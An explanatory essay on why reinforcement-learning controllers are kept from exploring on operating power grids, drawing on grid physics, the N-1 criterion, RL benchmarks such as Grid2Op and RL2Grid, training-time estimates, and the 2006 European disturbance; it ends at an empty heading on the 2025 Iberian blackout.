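# Why learning controllers are not allowed to explore on operating power grids

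## How a power grid is operated and how a learned controller is trained

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by letting it try actions and rewarding good results. It has produced programs that beat the best human players at Go, and since 2019 several European grid operators have encouraged researchers to try it on keeping an electricity grid running as demand, weather and equipment failures change the flow of power. The training happens in simulators. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (Kelly, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2020), a white paper for a competition in grid control, explains that because the methods rely on trial and error, "interaction with the physical power network is not possible during training".

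Control centres already switch lines by remote command, and a learning program could technically send the same commands. The obstacle is the harm a bad command could cause. Judging how serious that harm could be takes some knowledge of how a grid behaves and of what a learning controller does while it learns.

### Balance, flow and automatic disconnection

A power grid has two layers. The transmission grid carries bulk power between regions at roughly 100,000 to 765,000 volts, according to *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025). Higher voltage means less current for the same power, so less energy is lost as heat. At substations, where lines meet, transformers lower the voltage, and the distribution grid carries the power to customers, reaching homes at 120 or 240 volts. Transmission grids are meshed, with several paths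 between any two points. Most distribution grids branch like a tree, so a fault usually cuts off only the customers further along the branch.

The wires store no useful amount of energy, so generation has to match demand at every moment. The grid's frequency shows how closely the two match. All the conventional generators on a connected grid turn in step, at 50 cycles per second (50 Hz) in Europe and 60 in North America. They slow down when demand exceeds supply and speed up when supply exceeds demand. According to Kelly and colleagues, a deviation of about 2 Hz is likely to collapse a whole grid.

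Several layers of control keep the frequency far from that. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the continent's reliability standards, and its *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) orders these layers by when they act. When a large generator fails, the spinning mass of the remaining generators releases energy in the first 12 seconds. Governors, which work like cruise control in a car, raise generators' output over 10 to 60 seconds. Central software then adjusts selected power stations over one to ten minutes, and operators bring in reserves over the following hours. If the frequency still falls to a preset value, relays disconnect blocks of customers within seconds or less.

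Power divides among all the available paths in inverse proportion to their impedance, the opposition that each path offers to alternating current. If 300 MW flows over two parallel lines and one has twice the impedance of the other, that line carries 100 MW and the other carries 200 MW. Devices that steer power directly exist, but the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes them as too expensive for general use. Operators therefore control flows indirectly, by changing where power enters and leaves the grid or which paths are available. Disconnecting a line shifts its share of the power onto the others, which can overload a line far away.

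A power grid must stay within its operating limits. Each line has a thermal limit because current heats the metal, and a hot line stretches and sags towards trees or the ground. Voltage must stay near its nominal value, within about 10 per cent either way according to the white paper, and frequency must stay within its own band. Stability limits cap the power sent across a part of the grid so that, after a sudden fault, the generators stay in step and the voltage does not collapse.

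Relays protect the equipment when something goes wrong. The most common type on transmission lines divides the measured voltage by the measured current. A short circuit gives a high current and a low voltage, so the ratio is low and the relay opens the circuit breakers. This can take less than a tenth of a second for a fault on the line itself. A slower setting, which backs up the protection of more distant lines, waits one or two seconds.

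A badly overloaded line can produce the same reading on its protective relay as a distant fault. This happened on the Sammis-Star line in Ohio on 14 August 2003, at the start of a blackout that affected an estimated 50 million people. The relay worked as designed and tripped the line, although there was no fault. Another Ohio line, Dale-West Canton, carried 160 to 180 per cent of its normal rating for 20 minutes before it tripped. An overloaded line can be lost within a second or two, or it can stay in service long enough for an operator to act. Relay settings, wind and ground clearance all affect how long it lasts. A cascade is a series of such losses in which each one brings on the next.

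### The N-1 criterion

Because equipment can fail without warning, operators keep the grid within its limits and also apply the N-1 criterion, which requires that the loss of any single element not endanger the rest of the system.

Suppose three equal lines, each rated 400 MW, carry 750 MW between two regions. Each takes 250 MW. If one trips, the other two take 375 MW each, which is still under 400, so the criterion holds. Now raise the total to 850 MW. Each line carries about 283 MW, a comfortable 71 per cent of its rating, and every meter in the control room looks fine. But the loss of one line would put 425 MW on each of the others. The grid is inside all its limits and insecure at the same time. With these three lines the most it can carry securely is 800 MW. (Real lines often have a second, higher rating for emergencies, which changes the numbers and leaves the logic alone.)

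If one line actually trips during the 750 MW transfer, the two remaining lines stay within their ratings, but losing a second would put all 750 MW on a line built for 400. To meet the criterion again, operators have to cut the transfer to 400 MW or reroute power. NERC's policy at the time of the 2003 blackout gave them at most 30 minutes to do so. European law contains the same rule, and the *European Union Electricity Market Glossary* quotes a version that requires operators to restore compliance as soon as reasonably practicable.

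A line outage has the same effect on the grid whether lightning caused it or a controller that learns by trial opened the line to see what would happen. An experiment can therefore leave every flow within its limit and still use up the margin kept for the next accident.

### What a controller can do, and why operators want one

When a line nears its limit, operators have a few remedies, which Kelly and colleagues rank by cost. Topology actions are the cheapest. Line switching takes a line out of service or puts it back. Busbar splitting separates two busbars, the metal bars in a substation to which lines, generators and loads connect, and so turns one junction of the network into two. Either action needs only a remote command and shifts the flows almost at once.

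In redispatch, the operator orders one power station to produce more and another to produce less, which overrides the result of the electricity market. This costs more. It also takes longer, from minutes to hours, because generators can change output only at a limited rate and large units need time to start. The last resort is load shedding, the deliberate disconnection of customers. An operator can order it, and relays can carry it out in a fraction of a second.

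A controller might also adjust voltage set-points, the target voltages that automatic regulators on generators maintain. Operators change these targets over the course of a day, while the regulators respond within seconds.

Decisions of this kind happen on a slower timescale than protection. In the simulator that most of this research uses, a controller acts once every five minutes. If it opened the wrong line on a real grid, several relays could operate before it took its next reading.

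A learning program could help because wind and solar power have made flows harder to predict, and there are far too many possible topology actions to search while a line is overheating. *Potential and challenges of AI-powered decision support for short-term system operations* (Viebahn, Naglic and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator, using a small part of its 110,000-volt grid with only seven controllable substations. Changing one substation allowed about 200 configurations, changing two about 15,000, and changing three about 600,000. At one second per calculation, checking the last group would take roughly a week.

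Viebahn and colleagues then simulated a day in the near future with much more solar power. A "greedy" program, which made the best single change at each moment and ignored later effects, reduced the overloads but did not remove them. A controller trained by reinforcement learning removed them all by reconfiguring two or three substations. This is modest evidence, since it covers one day in a small part of one grid, but it shows why a learned controller is attractive. The heavy computation is done in advance, during training, so the controller can respond quickly when it is used. They envisaged a tool that would propose actions, while a human operator would still decide which to carry out.

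### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

The program that learns is called the agent, and what it acts on is called the environment, here a grid or a simulation of one. At each step the agent receives the state, a snapshot that typically includes each generator's output, the demand at each point, and the loading and status of each line. The agent then takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that scores the result.

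*RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), a set of standard test problems, builds the reward from three weighted parts. The first rewards the agent for every step that the grid keeps running, the second rewards spare capacity on the lines and penalizes overloads, and the third penalizes redispatch and energy lost in transmission. An episode is a run of steps from a starting state to an end. In RL2Grid, a full episode is a month of five-minute steps, though it ends early if the grid fails.

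The policy is the rule that maps a state to an action, and it is usually a neural network. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t),$$

where $r(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. Because the sum runs over the whole episode, an action that relieves a line at noon and causes trouble at the evening peak scores badly. In the usual set-up nobody gives the agent the probabilities with which one state leads to another. It has to learn the consequences of its actions from experience, and that requires exploration: taking actions whose results are uncertain, or which do not look best, in order to learn from what follows.

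One family of methods estimates a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in each state $s$, meaning the total reward to expect from taking that action now and acting well afterwards. In its simplest form, Q-learning, the agent corrects the estimate after each step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right].$$

Here $s'$ is the new state, $a'$ ranges over the actions available there, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. The bracket is the difference between the new estimate of the action's value and the old one. If the agent always took the action with the highest estimate, it might never correct an estimate that was too low for another action. An epsilon-greedy learner therefore takes the action with the highest estimate with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and draws one at random from the whole list with probability $\varepsilon$.

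The smallest RL2Grid task has 50 topology actions. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, each of the 49 actions that do not look best has a probability of 0.1/50, or 0.2 per cent, of being chosen at each decision. The random draw does not depend on the estimates, so the action that looks worst is as likely to be chosen as the one that looks second best.

Policy-gradient methods go about it differently. The network outputs a probability for every action, written $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, and the agent draws its action from those probabilities. In some state it might give 90 per cent to doing nothing, 8 per cent to splitting a particular substation, and 2 per cent to everything else together. Training then adjusts $\theta$ in the direction

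$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\; A(s,a),$$

averaged over many sampled actions, where $A(s,a)$ is how much better the action turned out than the average for that state. Actions that did better than expected become more probable, and the others less.

Such a learner tries bad-looking actions less often as it improves, so late in training it tries fewer of them than an epsilon-greedy learner does. It must still choose partly at random, because it can score only the actions it has tried. The same is true for redispatch, where the action is a quantity. The network typically outputs a mean and a spread, so an agent whose preferred change is 20 MW might try 17 MW one time and 26 MW the next. Engineers can freeze the policy and have it always take the action it rates highest only after training is over.

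### The competitions, the simulator and the benchmark

Most of the work on topology control grew out of Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), a series of competitions that RTE, the French transmission operator, launched in 2019. The survey by van der Sar and colleagues covers the series up to 2023. The first round used a test grid with 14 substations and allowed only topology actions. In 2020 the grid grew to 36 substations, with about 65,000 possible actions, and then to 118; the organisers also added an opponent that disconnected lines without warning. The 2021 round rewarded agents for alerting a human operator in time. The 2022 round, repeated in 2023, used an energy mix with less than 3 per cent fossil fuel.

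Entries that relied on learning alone rarely won. In a typical winning entry, a neural network proposed a few actions, and the program simulated each of them and carried out the one that left the lines least loaded. Most entries also followed a simple rule of doing nothing until a line came close to its limit. The 2022 winner combined learning with tree search, the method behind the program AlphaZero, but the second- and third-placed entries had no learned component.

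Nearly all of these rounds ran on Grid2Op, RTE's open-source simulator. It calculates the alternating-current flows for each five-minute step and imposes some of the constraints of real operation. A line that stays overloaded for too long disconnects and remains out for a set time. By default, an agent may change one substation and one line per step, and must then wait before changing the same equipment again. If a generator or a group of customers loses its connection, the episode ends.

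RL2Grid builds on Grid2Op. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed it with RTE, the German operator 50Hertz, Britain's National Grid ESO and others, so that different learning methods could be compared under the same conditions. It has 39 basic tasks on seven grids, plus versions with explicit safety constraints. Newer benchmarks include *PowerZooJax* (2026), but the original test grid is still used. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) trains its agents on this 14-substation network in episodes of 8,064 steps, or 28 days.

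These simulators leave out a lot. Marchesini and colleagues point out that real transmission grids can have thousands of nodes, that the demand and generation data are synthetic, and that a random opponent is a poor substitute for checking the loss of each element in turn, which the N-1 criterion requires. Kelly and colleagues excluded the millisecond action of protection equipment from the competition. A failed episode, however, uses only computing time. The program loads a new starting state and the agent tries again.

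## What counts as exploration on a live grid, and how much of it learning needs

Almost every control action on a live grid has a slightly uncertain result, and engineers learn something from many of them. A rule against exploration that covered all these actions would make the grid impossible to run, so the rule needs a narrower definition of exploration.

### A definition and five hard cases

A controller explores online when three conditions hold at once:

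- It acts on a grid that is serving customers.
- Some of its actions have uncertain results, or are not the ones that its own estimates rate best.
- The results change its policy, and its designers let it take those actions for that reason.

Van der Sar and colleagues distinguish between the policy a method is improving and the behaviour policy, which picks the actions the method learns from. Q-learning can improve one policy while a different one acts, but most policy-gradient methods learn only from the actions of the policy they are improving. Online exploration depends on the behaviour policy, that is, on whatever sends commands to the circuit breakers. A program that learns from the recorded decisions of human operators therefore does no exploring of its own.

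*A frozen policy acting on the live grid* does not explore, because it no longer learns from what happens. It may still do harm, and it may still choose actions at random. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, trained a policy on the 14-substation test grid with 219 possible actions. The policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability across actions, fell from about 5.35 to 1.40. An even spread over 219 actions has an entropy of ln 219, or 5.39, so the policy started out choosing almost uniformly at random. An entropy of 1.40 is equivalent to choosing at random among about four equally likely actions. If engineers froze that policy and kept sampling actions from it, the grid would face the risks of exploration without the policy learning from the results.

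*A policy retrained overnight on recorded states* is harder to classify because the answer depends on what the records contain. If they contain demand, weather and line flows, used as starting points for simulated episodes, all the exploration happens in the simulator. If they also contain the results of the policy's own actions that day, the policy is learning from its live behaviour a few hours later.

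*A controller fine-tuned from the results of its own live actions* is the central case. It counts as exploring online even if it is greedy, meaning that it always takes the action with the highest estimated value. Some of its estimates are wrong, so sooner or later it takes an overrated action, receives a poor reward and lowers the estimate. Its designers included the update rule for this purpose. Greedy learning is still a milder form of exploration than epsilon-greedy learning.

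*An operator trying an unfamiliar switching measure* is usually not exploring in this sense. The operator picks the measure because it looks like the best remedy available, normally after simulating it, and anything the control room learns is a by-product. Such departures are probably uncommon, since RL2Grid, by Marchesini and colleagues, reports that human operators change the topology based on past practice. An operator who switches a line to find out what happens is running a test, and grid operators do run planned tests. An operator trying one measure differs from a learning program mainly in studying it first and making fewer trials.

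A classical adaptive controller might re-estimate a few parameters from a generator's measured response and retune itself. If it learns only from disturbances that occur anyway, it is not exploring. Some designs add a small probing signal to get a clearer response. This meets the definition of exploration, but few engineers would object if they had calculated the signal's largest possible effect. The definition therefore includes some harmless practices, and the prohibition makes most sense when it covers exploration whose worst result nobody has bounded in advance.

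### The argument in four premises

The case against online exploration can be set out like this:

1. Some exploratory actions have results that are unknown beforehand and may be severe.
2. Those results cannot be undone.
3. Their expected cost exceeds the value of what the controller learns.
4. The rules for operating a grid require assurance before a controller acts, and an exploring controller cannot give it.

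Therefore no learning controller should explore on a grid that is serving customers.

Whether exploration has severe results is an empirical question that depends on the grid, how heavily loaded it is and which actions the controller may take. Irreversibility is partly empirical too, since a breaker can reclose within seconds but a hospital cannot recover a lost hour of supply. Comparing the harm from exploration with its benefit requires estimates of both and a judgement about how much avoiding an outage is worth. Anyone can look up what the rules require, but rules can change. If they only express the first three premises in legal form, they add no further reason for the prohibition, although they can stop an experiment on their own.

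Whether a live trial is acceptable depends mostly on how its possible harm compares with the value of what it teaches. A severe and irreversible result might be acceptable if it were improbable enough and the lesson valuable enough. But a live trial teaches a lot only where a simulator predicts its result badly, and in those cases engineers have no reliable way to check the trial first.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls direct use of ordinary reinforcement learning on real grids unacceptable, because random exploration can break critical constraints. It also argues that controllers trained entirely in simulation are not guaranteed to work on the real system, and concludes that researchers need a way to train safely on it. According to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues,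 2024), training in real environments has so far been rare and happens mostly in low-risk settings such as building energy management, where a bad action may make an office uncomfortable.

A learner could leave out the actions that look dangerous, but theoretical work on agents in general shows that it would then give up *asymptotic optimality*. An asymptotically optimal agent eventually acts as well as possible in every environment of some broad class. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that such an agent must explore infinitely often, each time for as long as future rewards matter to the present decision. The criterion gives no incentive to avoid traps, because once the agent is in a trap all its actions are equally bad and therefore equally optimal. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that in sufficiently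 difficult environments asymptotically optimal agents end up destroyed or incapacitated. The intuition is that an agent can rule out a hidden benefit in an untried action only by trying it, and one of the untried actions may be ruinous.

The theorem shows that a learner cannot be certain of finding the best policy in an unknown system without ever risking ruin. It does not prove that a learning controller would black out a grid, because engineers know the physics of power flow and don't need a controller that could master every possible environment.

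The points above all concern harm, but time also limits exploration. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists time, along with safety and cost, among the reasons an agent often cannot interact freely with its real environment, and for grid control the time required can be calculated.

### Training time at one decision every five minutes

A controller that decides every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, or 105,120 a year. At that rate, it would need about 9.5 years to make a million decisions and about 95 years to make ten million.

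Published training runs range from under a million steps to tens of millions. In *MARL2GRID-TR*, a benchmark in which several agents can share control of one grid, Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues (2026) trained redispatch controllers on a 118-substation grid with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common policy-gradient method. The single-agent version needed roughly 10 million steps to reach its best performance. *Learning to Run Power Networks* reports about 40 million steps for its AlphaZero-style agent on only 14 substations, equivalent to 380 years of live operation. A simplified version that searched without guidance from a neural network needed 25 million steps, or 238 years.

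The same paper gives a budget of only about 100,000 steps for a refined PPO agent, which comes to just over 11 months at five minutes per step. The count probably leaves out quiet periods, since agents of this kind normally act only when a line is close to its limit, and 100,000 steps would otherwise fill only about a dozen of the paper's 28-day episodes. Training on a live grid would then take longer than 11 months, because the quiet periods have to pass as well. Dmitruka and Freivalds state that their training skipped stable periods. Their 200,000 steps would take 1.9 years if the grid were always under stress, and 19 years if it were under stress a tenth of the time.

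The budget for one training run also understates the total work, because researchers rarely train only once. In MARL2GRID-TR, they searched over settings such as the learning rate, then trained each method five times from scratch. The experiments used about 120,000 processor-hours. The chosen settings trained on ten copies of the grid in parallel. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that a real system often exists in only one copy, which rules out methods that train on parallel copies.

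A learner with a 5 per cent chance of acting at random at each decision would take about 5,256 random actions a year, or 14 a day. Epsilon-greedy learners usually start with a much higher rate and lower it during training. In RL2Grid, DQN (Q-learning with a neural network) makes its first update only after 20,000 steps, so on a live grid it would act for 69 days before correcting any of its estimates.

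Even 5,256 random actions a year would give a learner little data on each action. The full list of topology actions for RL2Grid's 14-substation grid has 209 entries, so each would come up about 25 times a year. One of its 118-substation grids has 72,461, so each would come up once in about 14 years. A learner needs to know how an action turns out on a windy night as well as on a hot afternoon, and a single trial shows its effect in only one state of the grid.

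### How long untrained policies keep a simulated grid running

Simulations give a rough idea of how the early part of such training would go. In *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, Dogoulis and Cordy (2026) used grids of three sizes to test a policy that picks every action at random from the list. An untrained network behaves in much the same way, as the starting entropy of 5.35 shows. The usual comparison is a policy that never acts.

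| Policy | Substations | Average survival, in five-minute steps | Equivalent time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 14 | 1.6 of 2,017 | 8 minutes | Dogoulis and Cordy |
| Random | 36 | 42.6 of 2,017 | 3.6 hours | Dogoulis and Cordy |
| Random | 118 | 13.2 of 2,017 | 66 minutes | Dogoulis and Cordy |
| Do nothing | 14 | 847 of 8,064 | 2.9 days | *Learning to Run Power Networks* |
| Do nothing | 14 | 1,584 of 6,048 | 5.5 days | Dmitruka and Freivalds |
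| Do nothing | 14 | 18% of 8,064 | 5 days | Marchesini and colleagues, MARL2GRID-TR |
| Do nothing | 118 | 29% of 2,017 | 2 days | Marchesini and colleagues, MARL2GRID-TR |

Doing nothing beats acting at random by a wide margin, and it can also beat a trained agent. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, a plain DQN agent kept the grid running for 89 steps after training, or about seven and a half hours, while doing nothing kept it running for nearly three days. Training can help. Dogoulis and Cordy's ordinary PPO agent lasted 1,679 of 2,017 steps on a 14-substation grid, but only 113 steps on a 118-substation grid where an opponent also disconnects lines.

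These figures don't predict how long a real grid would last. The test cases are deliberately stressful, and under the do-nothing policy no operators redispatch power stations. Dogoulis and Cordy's averages come from only five test episodes per grid. Losing one group of customers ends an episode, so eight minutes to failure may mean that one town has lost power while the rest of the grid still works. However, the simulator leaves out the fast behaviour of protection equipment, so it cannot show some of the ways a bad action gets worse.

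A stronger objection to reading the table as a forecast is that an exploring controller would mix its random actions with sensible ones, and a single random action is much less dangerous than an unbroken run of them. Marchesini and colleagues ranked the topology actions in RL2Grid by how often the simulated grid kept running after each one, and most scored well. So most of 5,256 random actions a year would probably do no visible damage. But if one in a thousand caused a failure, that would still be about five failures a year.

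A learning controller also learns little from failures. In MARL2GRID-TR, the topology agents failed on the larger grids partly because early random actions often led to states from which the grid could not recover. On a live grid, the learner would then have to wait for the operators to restore the system, and would have learned mostly about failing grids.

### Rare faults and a changing grid

A controller can learn little from most moments on a well-run grid. Dogoulis and Cordy observe that doing nothing is often the best action when the system is far from its limits, while good decisions become crucial near an overload. *Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach* (2020) found a number of simulated scenarios in which no line exceeded its limit even though nobody intervened. Operators of real grids work to keep lines within their limits, and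 the better they do this, the less a controller can learn by watching or taking part.

The faults that matter most are rarer still. Take one that happens on average once in ten years and leaves an hour in which to respond. If such faults arrive independently, the chance of seeing none in ten years of training is $e^{-1}$, or 37 per cent. When one does arrive, the hour contains 12 decisions, and with a 5 per cent chance of a random action the learner makes on average 0.6 exploratory moves. That is one experiment under those conditions every 17 years or so. Raising the exploration rate during emergencies would give more data, at the moment when the grid has the least margin for a mistake. (Demonstrating that a controller is safe against rare faults raises a related statistical problem, which belongs with the evidence for safety.)

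In simulation, researchers choose what the agent experiences. They can add an opponent that disconnects lines, or skip to the hours when a line is near its limit. MARL2GRID-TR used February data to train on its 118-substation redispatch task because February is a demanding month. On a live grid, February provides only 8,064 five-minute decisions a year, so ten million steps of February experience would take 1,240 years.

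The grid would not stay the same for even ten years. Van der Sar and colleagues cite projections that energy consumption in the Netherlands will grow by 30 per cent between 2024 and 2033, while the share of controllable sources, which can change their output on request, will fall by about 40 per cent. A controller that began learning in early 2024 would reach its millionth decision in the middle of 2033. By then, much of its experience would come from a grid with lower consumption and a larger share of controllable sources. Common learning rules assume that the probabilities of each result from a given action in a given state stay the same. When new lines and generators change those probabilities, old experience can mislead the controller.

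New equipment can also change the list of actions. Dogoulis and Cordy note that a strong competition agent built for one grid cannot be reused on another without regenerating its action list, which takes a lot of computation. A new substation is a smaller change than a new grid, but it adds inputs and actions that were not part of the old policy's training.

### How far pre-training and better methods cut the need

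Engineers would presumably train the controller in a simulator first, give it the operators' rules of thumb, and leave only the last adjustments to experience on the live grid.

This reply is strong on small grids. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, the refined PPO agent used about 400 times fewer steps than the AlphaZero-style one and still survived for 92 per cent of an episode. Simple rules also reduce the experience an agent needs. When the RL2Grid agents had to stay idle until a line reached 95 per cent of its capacity, DQN's survival rose from 7 to 86 per cent of the month on 14 substations with 50 actions, and PPO's rose from 74 to 99 per cent. *Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach* cut training sharply by having experts choose the scenarios, and its agent's performance levelled off after about 14 batches of episodes.

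These rules help less on larger grids. On a grid with 36 substations and an opponent, the better of two such rules raised PPO's survival from 6 to 29 per cent of the month. In MARL2GRID-TR, the idle rule made topology control worse. Survival fell to about 20 per cent, from the 84 per cent that the best agents reached during training without the rule. Each agent controlled only part of the grid, and the rule left them too few chances to practise coordinated moves. On a live grid, a controller with an idle rule would make far fewer random moves, but it would make all of them when a line was already close to its limit.

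Much of the saving comes from gathering the experience in simulation instead. One curriculum method that *Learning to Run Power Networks* tested begins with a brute-force search that collects about 50 gigabytes of simulated trajectories. A neural network learns to imitate the best of them before reinforcement learning starts. It raised survival from 40 to 51 per cent. Dogoulis and Cordy used a neural network, trained on simulated outcomes to predict overloads, to cut the choice on their largest grid from 73,357 actions to 512 at a time. These methods reduce the need for live trials to the extent that the simulator is accurate. None of these studies measured how many live decisions a pre-trained controller would still need, so the number could be a few hundred or a few hundred thousand.

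Pre-training therefore considerably weakens the objection that learning on a live grid takes too long, when the plan is to fine-tune a controller that already works. It helps much less with rare faults, because a short period of live fine-tuning will almost certainly include none.

The objection that learning would take too long is also limited to slow decisions on a single grid. A controller that adjusted voltage once a second would make a million decisions in under 12 days. An operator with a hundred distribution feeders could collect a century of experience in a year, if the feeders were similar enough for one policy to serve them all. In those cases, the argument against live exploration has to rest on the harm that a bad action can do.

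## How one control action can start a cascade

A bad control action on a power grid is dangerous mainly because it may start a cascade. A grid with four lines is enough to show how this happens.

### A coupler that overloads two lines

Suppose a power station at S sends 400 MW to a city at T over two routes, one through busbar A and the other through busbar B. The busbars are in the same substation, and the coupler between them is open. Each line is rated at 250 MW. The lines differ in reactance, which makes up most of the impedance of a high-voltage line.

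| Line | Reactance | Flow, coupler open (MW) | Flow, coupler closed (MW) | Flow after S-A trips (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-A | 1 | 200 | 300 | 0 |
| A-T | 3 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| S-B | 3 | 200 | 100 | 400 |
| B-T | 1 | 200 | 300 | 300 |

With the coupler open, each route has a total reactance of 4, so they share the power equally. Every line runs at 80 per cent of its rating.

Then a controller closes the coupler. Power from S now reaches the joined busbars over two parallel lines with reactances of 1 and 3, so three quarters of it flows through S-A. Three quarters of the power leaving the busbars flows through B-T, so the coupler carries 200 MW from A to B. S-A and B-T, which were comfortably within their ratings before the coupler closed, are now at 120 per cent of them.

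They may stay in service for some minutes, and if the controller opens the coupler again in that time, the flows return to 200 MW each. But if S-A trips first, S-B must carry all 400 MW, 160 per cent of its rating. S-B then trips too, and the city loses its supply.

Closing the coupler reduces the power the grid can carry without an overload from 500 MW to 333 MW. This is counterintuitive, because closing it adds a connection and lowers the total reactance between S and T from 2 to 1.5. But if all four reactances are equal and the power station feeds in at A instead of S, closing the same coupler cuts the largest flow from 300 MW to 200 MW. Whether the action helps or harms depends on conditions elsewhere in the grid. A computer with an accurate model can calculate the effect almost instantly, but without that calculation, an operator or controller can only guess.

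The example grid did not meet the N-1 criterion even at the start, because losing either route would have put 400 MW on lines built for 250 MW. It could still have run for years before a fault started a cascade, but closing the coupler started one without a fault.

### An action that looks free

An overload lowers the reward, so the controller can learn that it made a mistake. Other actions remove the grid's security but barely change the reward.

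In the earlier example, three equal lines, each rated 400 MW, together carry 750 MW. If a controller opens one, the other two carry 375 MW each, which is within their ratings. But if a fault then disconnects one of those two, the last line is overloaded with all 750 MW and trips, and the whole corridor is lost.

A reward like the one in RL2Grid, which gives credit for spare capacity, would drop somewhat here, because the lines go from 63 to 94 per cent of their rating. At a transfer of 600 MW the harm is harder to see, because opening a line raises the loading of the other two from 50 to 75 per cent, which looks safe. That loading would be safe in a corridor of five lines, where losing one would leave 375 MW on each of the others, but here losing another line would put all 600 MW on the last one. A reward that depends only on average loading is the same in both cases. Opening the line may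 even earn a higher reward than doing nothing, if it happens to relieve an overload somewhere else.

The learner would discover the harm only if a second line failed while the first was open. If each of the two remaining lines fails once a year on average, the chance that one of them fails in a given hour is about 1 in 4,400. A learner could open the line for an hour thousands of times without causing a collapse, and become steadily more confident that the action is safe. The expected reward that training tries to maximise includes the rare collapse, but the learner's estimate of that reward reflects only the outcomes it has encountered.

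Designers can simulate the loss of each grid element after every control action and subtract a penalty from the reward if any of those losses would cause an overload, so that the harm shows up immediately. Because the penalty comes from a model of the grid, the learner can receive it just as well in a simulator. Without the model, the harm would show up on the live grid only if one of those losses actually happened, so exploring there is an ineffective way to learn about it as well as a risky one.

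### The European disturbance of 4 November 2006

Both mechanisms appeared on the same evening in northern Germany. *Final Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006* starts its account with a ship. The report is the investigation by the Union for the Co-ordination of Transmission of Electricity (UCTE), then the association of continental Europe's transmission operators.

A shipyard asked the German operator E.ON Netz to switch off the 380,000-volt line between Conneforde and Diele at 1 a.m. on 5 November so that a new cruise ship could travel down the river Ems to the sea. E.ON Netz had done this several times before. E.ON Netz and two neighbouring operators, RWE in Germany and TenneT in the Netherlands, checked the plan, found that the grid would be heavily loaded but secure, and agreed to reduce the capacity for trade across the Dutch border.

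The shipyard then asked to bring the switching forward by three hours. E.ON Netz agreed on 3 November but did not tell its neighbours until 19:00 the next day, too late to reduce the scheduled exports. Shortly before the switching, RWE ran an N-1 calculation for its own grid and again found it secure. E.ON Netz's staff assumed that their grid would be secure too, without running the calculation.

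They opened the line's two circuits at 21:38 and 21:39. Power moved onto other lines, and the flow from Landesbergen to Wehrendorf, on a line joining the E.ON Netz and RWE grids, rose by more than 600 MW. Nothing tripped, but UCTE's later simulations showed that losing either of two other lines at that moment would have tripped Landesbergen-Wehrendorf immediately. For the next half hour the grid was in the same condition as the three-line corridor with one line open.

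The margin on this line was also smaller than E.ON Netz's staff believed. The relay at their own end, Landesbergen, would trip the line at 3,000 amperes (A), but RWE's relay at the Wehrendorf end would trip it at 2,100 A. E.ON Netz said its dispatchers did not know about the lower setting. RWE replied that it had supplied the figure years earlier, and it also mentioned the settings in a telephone call that evening.

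After 22:00 the flow rose slowly, mostly because of ordinary changes in cross-border exchange around the hour. At 22:08 RWE called to ask for urgent action. Redispatch would have taken too long by then, and German rules required operators to try topology actions first because these cost nothing. E.ON Netz's staff decided to couple two busbars at Landesbergen. They estimated from experience, without a load-flow calculation, that this would lower the current on the line by about 80 A.

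The coupler closed at 22:10:11. According to UCTE's simulation, the current rose by 67 A. At 22:10:13 the relay at Wehrendorf tripped the line. Other lines then overloaded and tripped one after another through Germany, Austria, Croatia and Hungary, and by 22:10:28 the continental grid had split into three areas.

| Area | Power balance after the split | Extreme frequency |
|---|---|---|
| West | about 8,900 MW short | 49 Hz |
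| North-east | surplus of similar size | 51.4 Hz |
| South-east | about 800 MW short | 49.7 Hz |

In the western area, relays disconnected customers automatically as the frequency fell. They cut about 17,000 MW of demand, almost twice the original shortfall, because about 10,900 MW of generation also tripped. Much of that generation came from small wind and heat-and-power plants that were set to disconnect at low frequency. More than 15 million households lost power. The automatic defences stopped the collapse there, and operators reconnected the three areas within 38 minutes.

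People made all the decisions that evening, but the final action was a topology action, of the kind a learning controller would choose from its list. It tripped the first line within two seconds, and the continent's grid split apart within about 17 seconds. The prediction behind the action was wrong by 147 A, only 7 per cent of the current at which the relay operated.

UCTE concluded that the coupling "cannot be considered as a cause of the disturbance", because the grid was already insecure once the Conneforde-Diele line opened. That is a fair assignment of blame, but it also means the disturbance is not evidence that a single topology action can split a grid that meets the N-1 criterion. The split took two actions half an hour apart, on an evening with heavy flows. An exploring controller would take both kinds of action, though, and an ordinary reward would not show it that the first had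 made the second dangerous.

A learning controller that simulated each action first, as the typical winning entries in the L2RPN competitions did, would probably have left the coupler open. UCTE's investigators got the right answer from a simulation that used a snapshot of the grid taken ten minutes before the coupling. The case is therefore evidence against acting without a calculation, whether a person or a controller takes the action. It doesn't support learning from experience either, because E.ON Netz had opened the Conneforde-Diele line safely on several occasions, and a learner trained on those occasions would have rated the action as safe.

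### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

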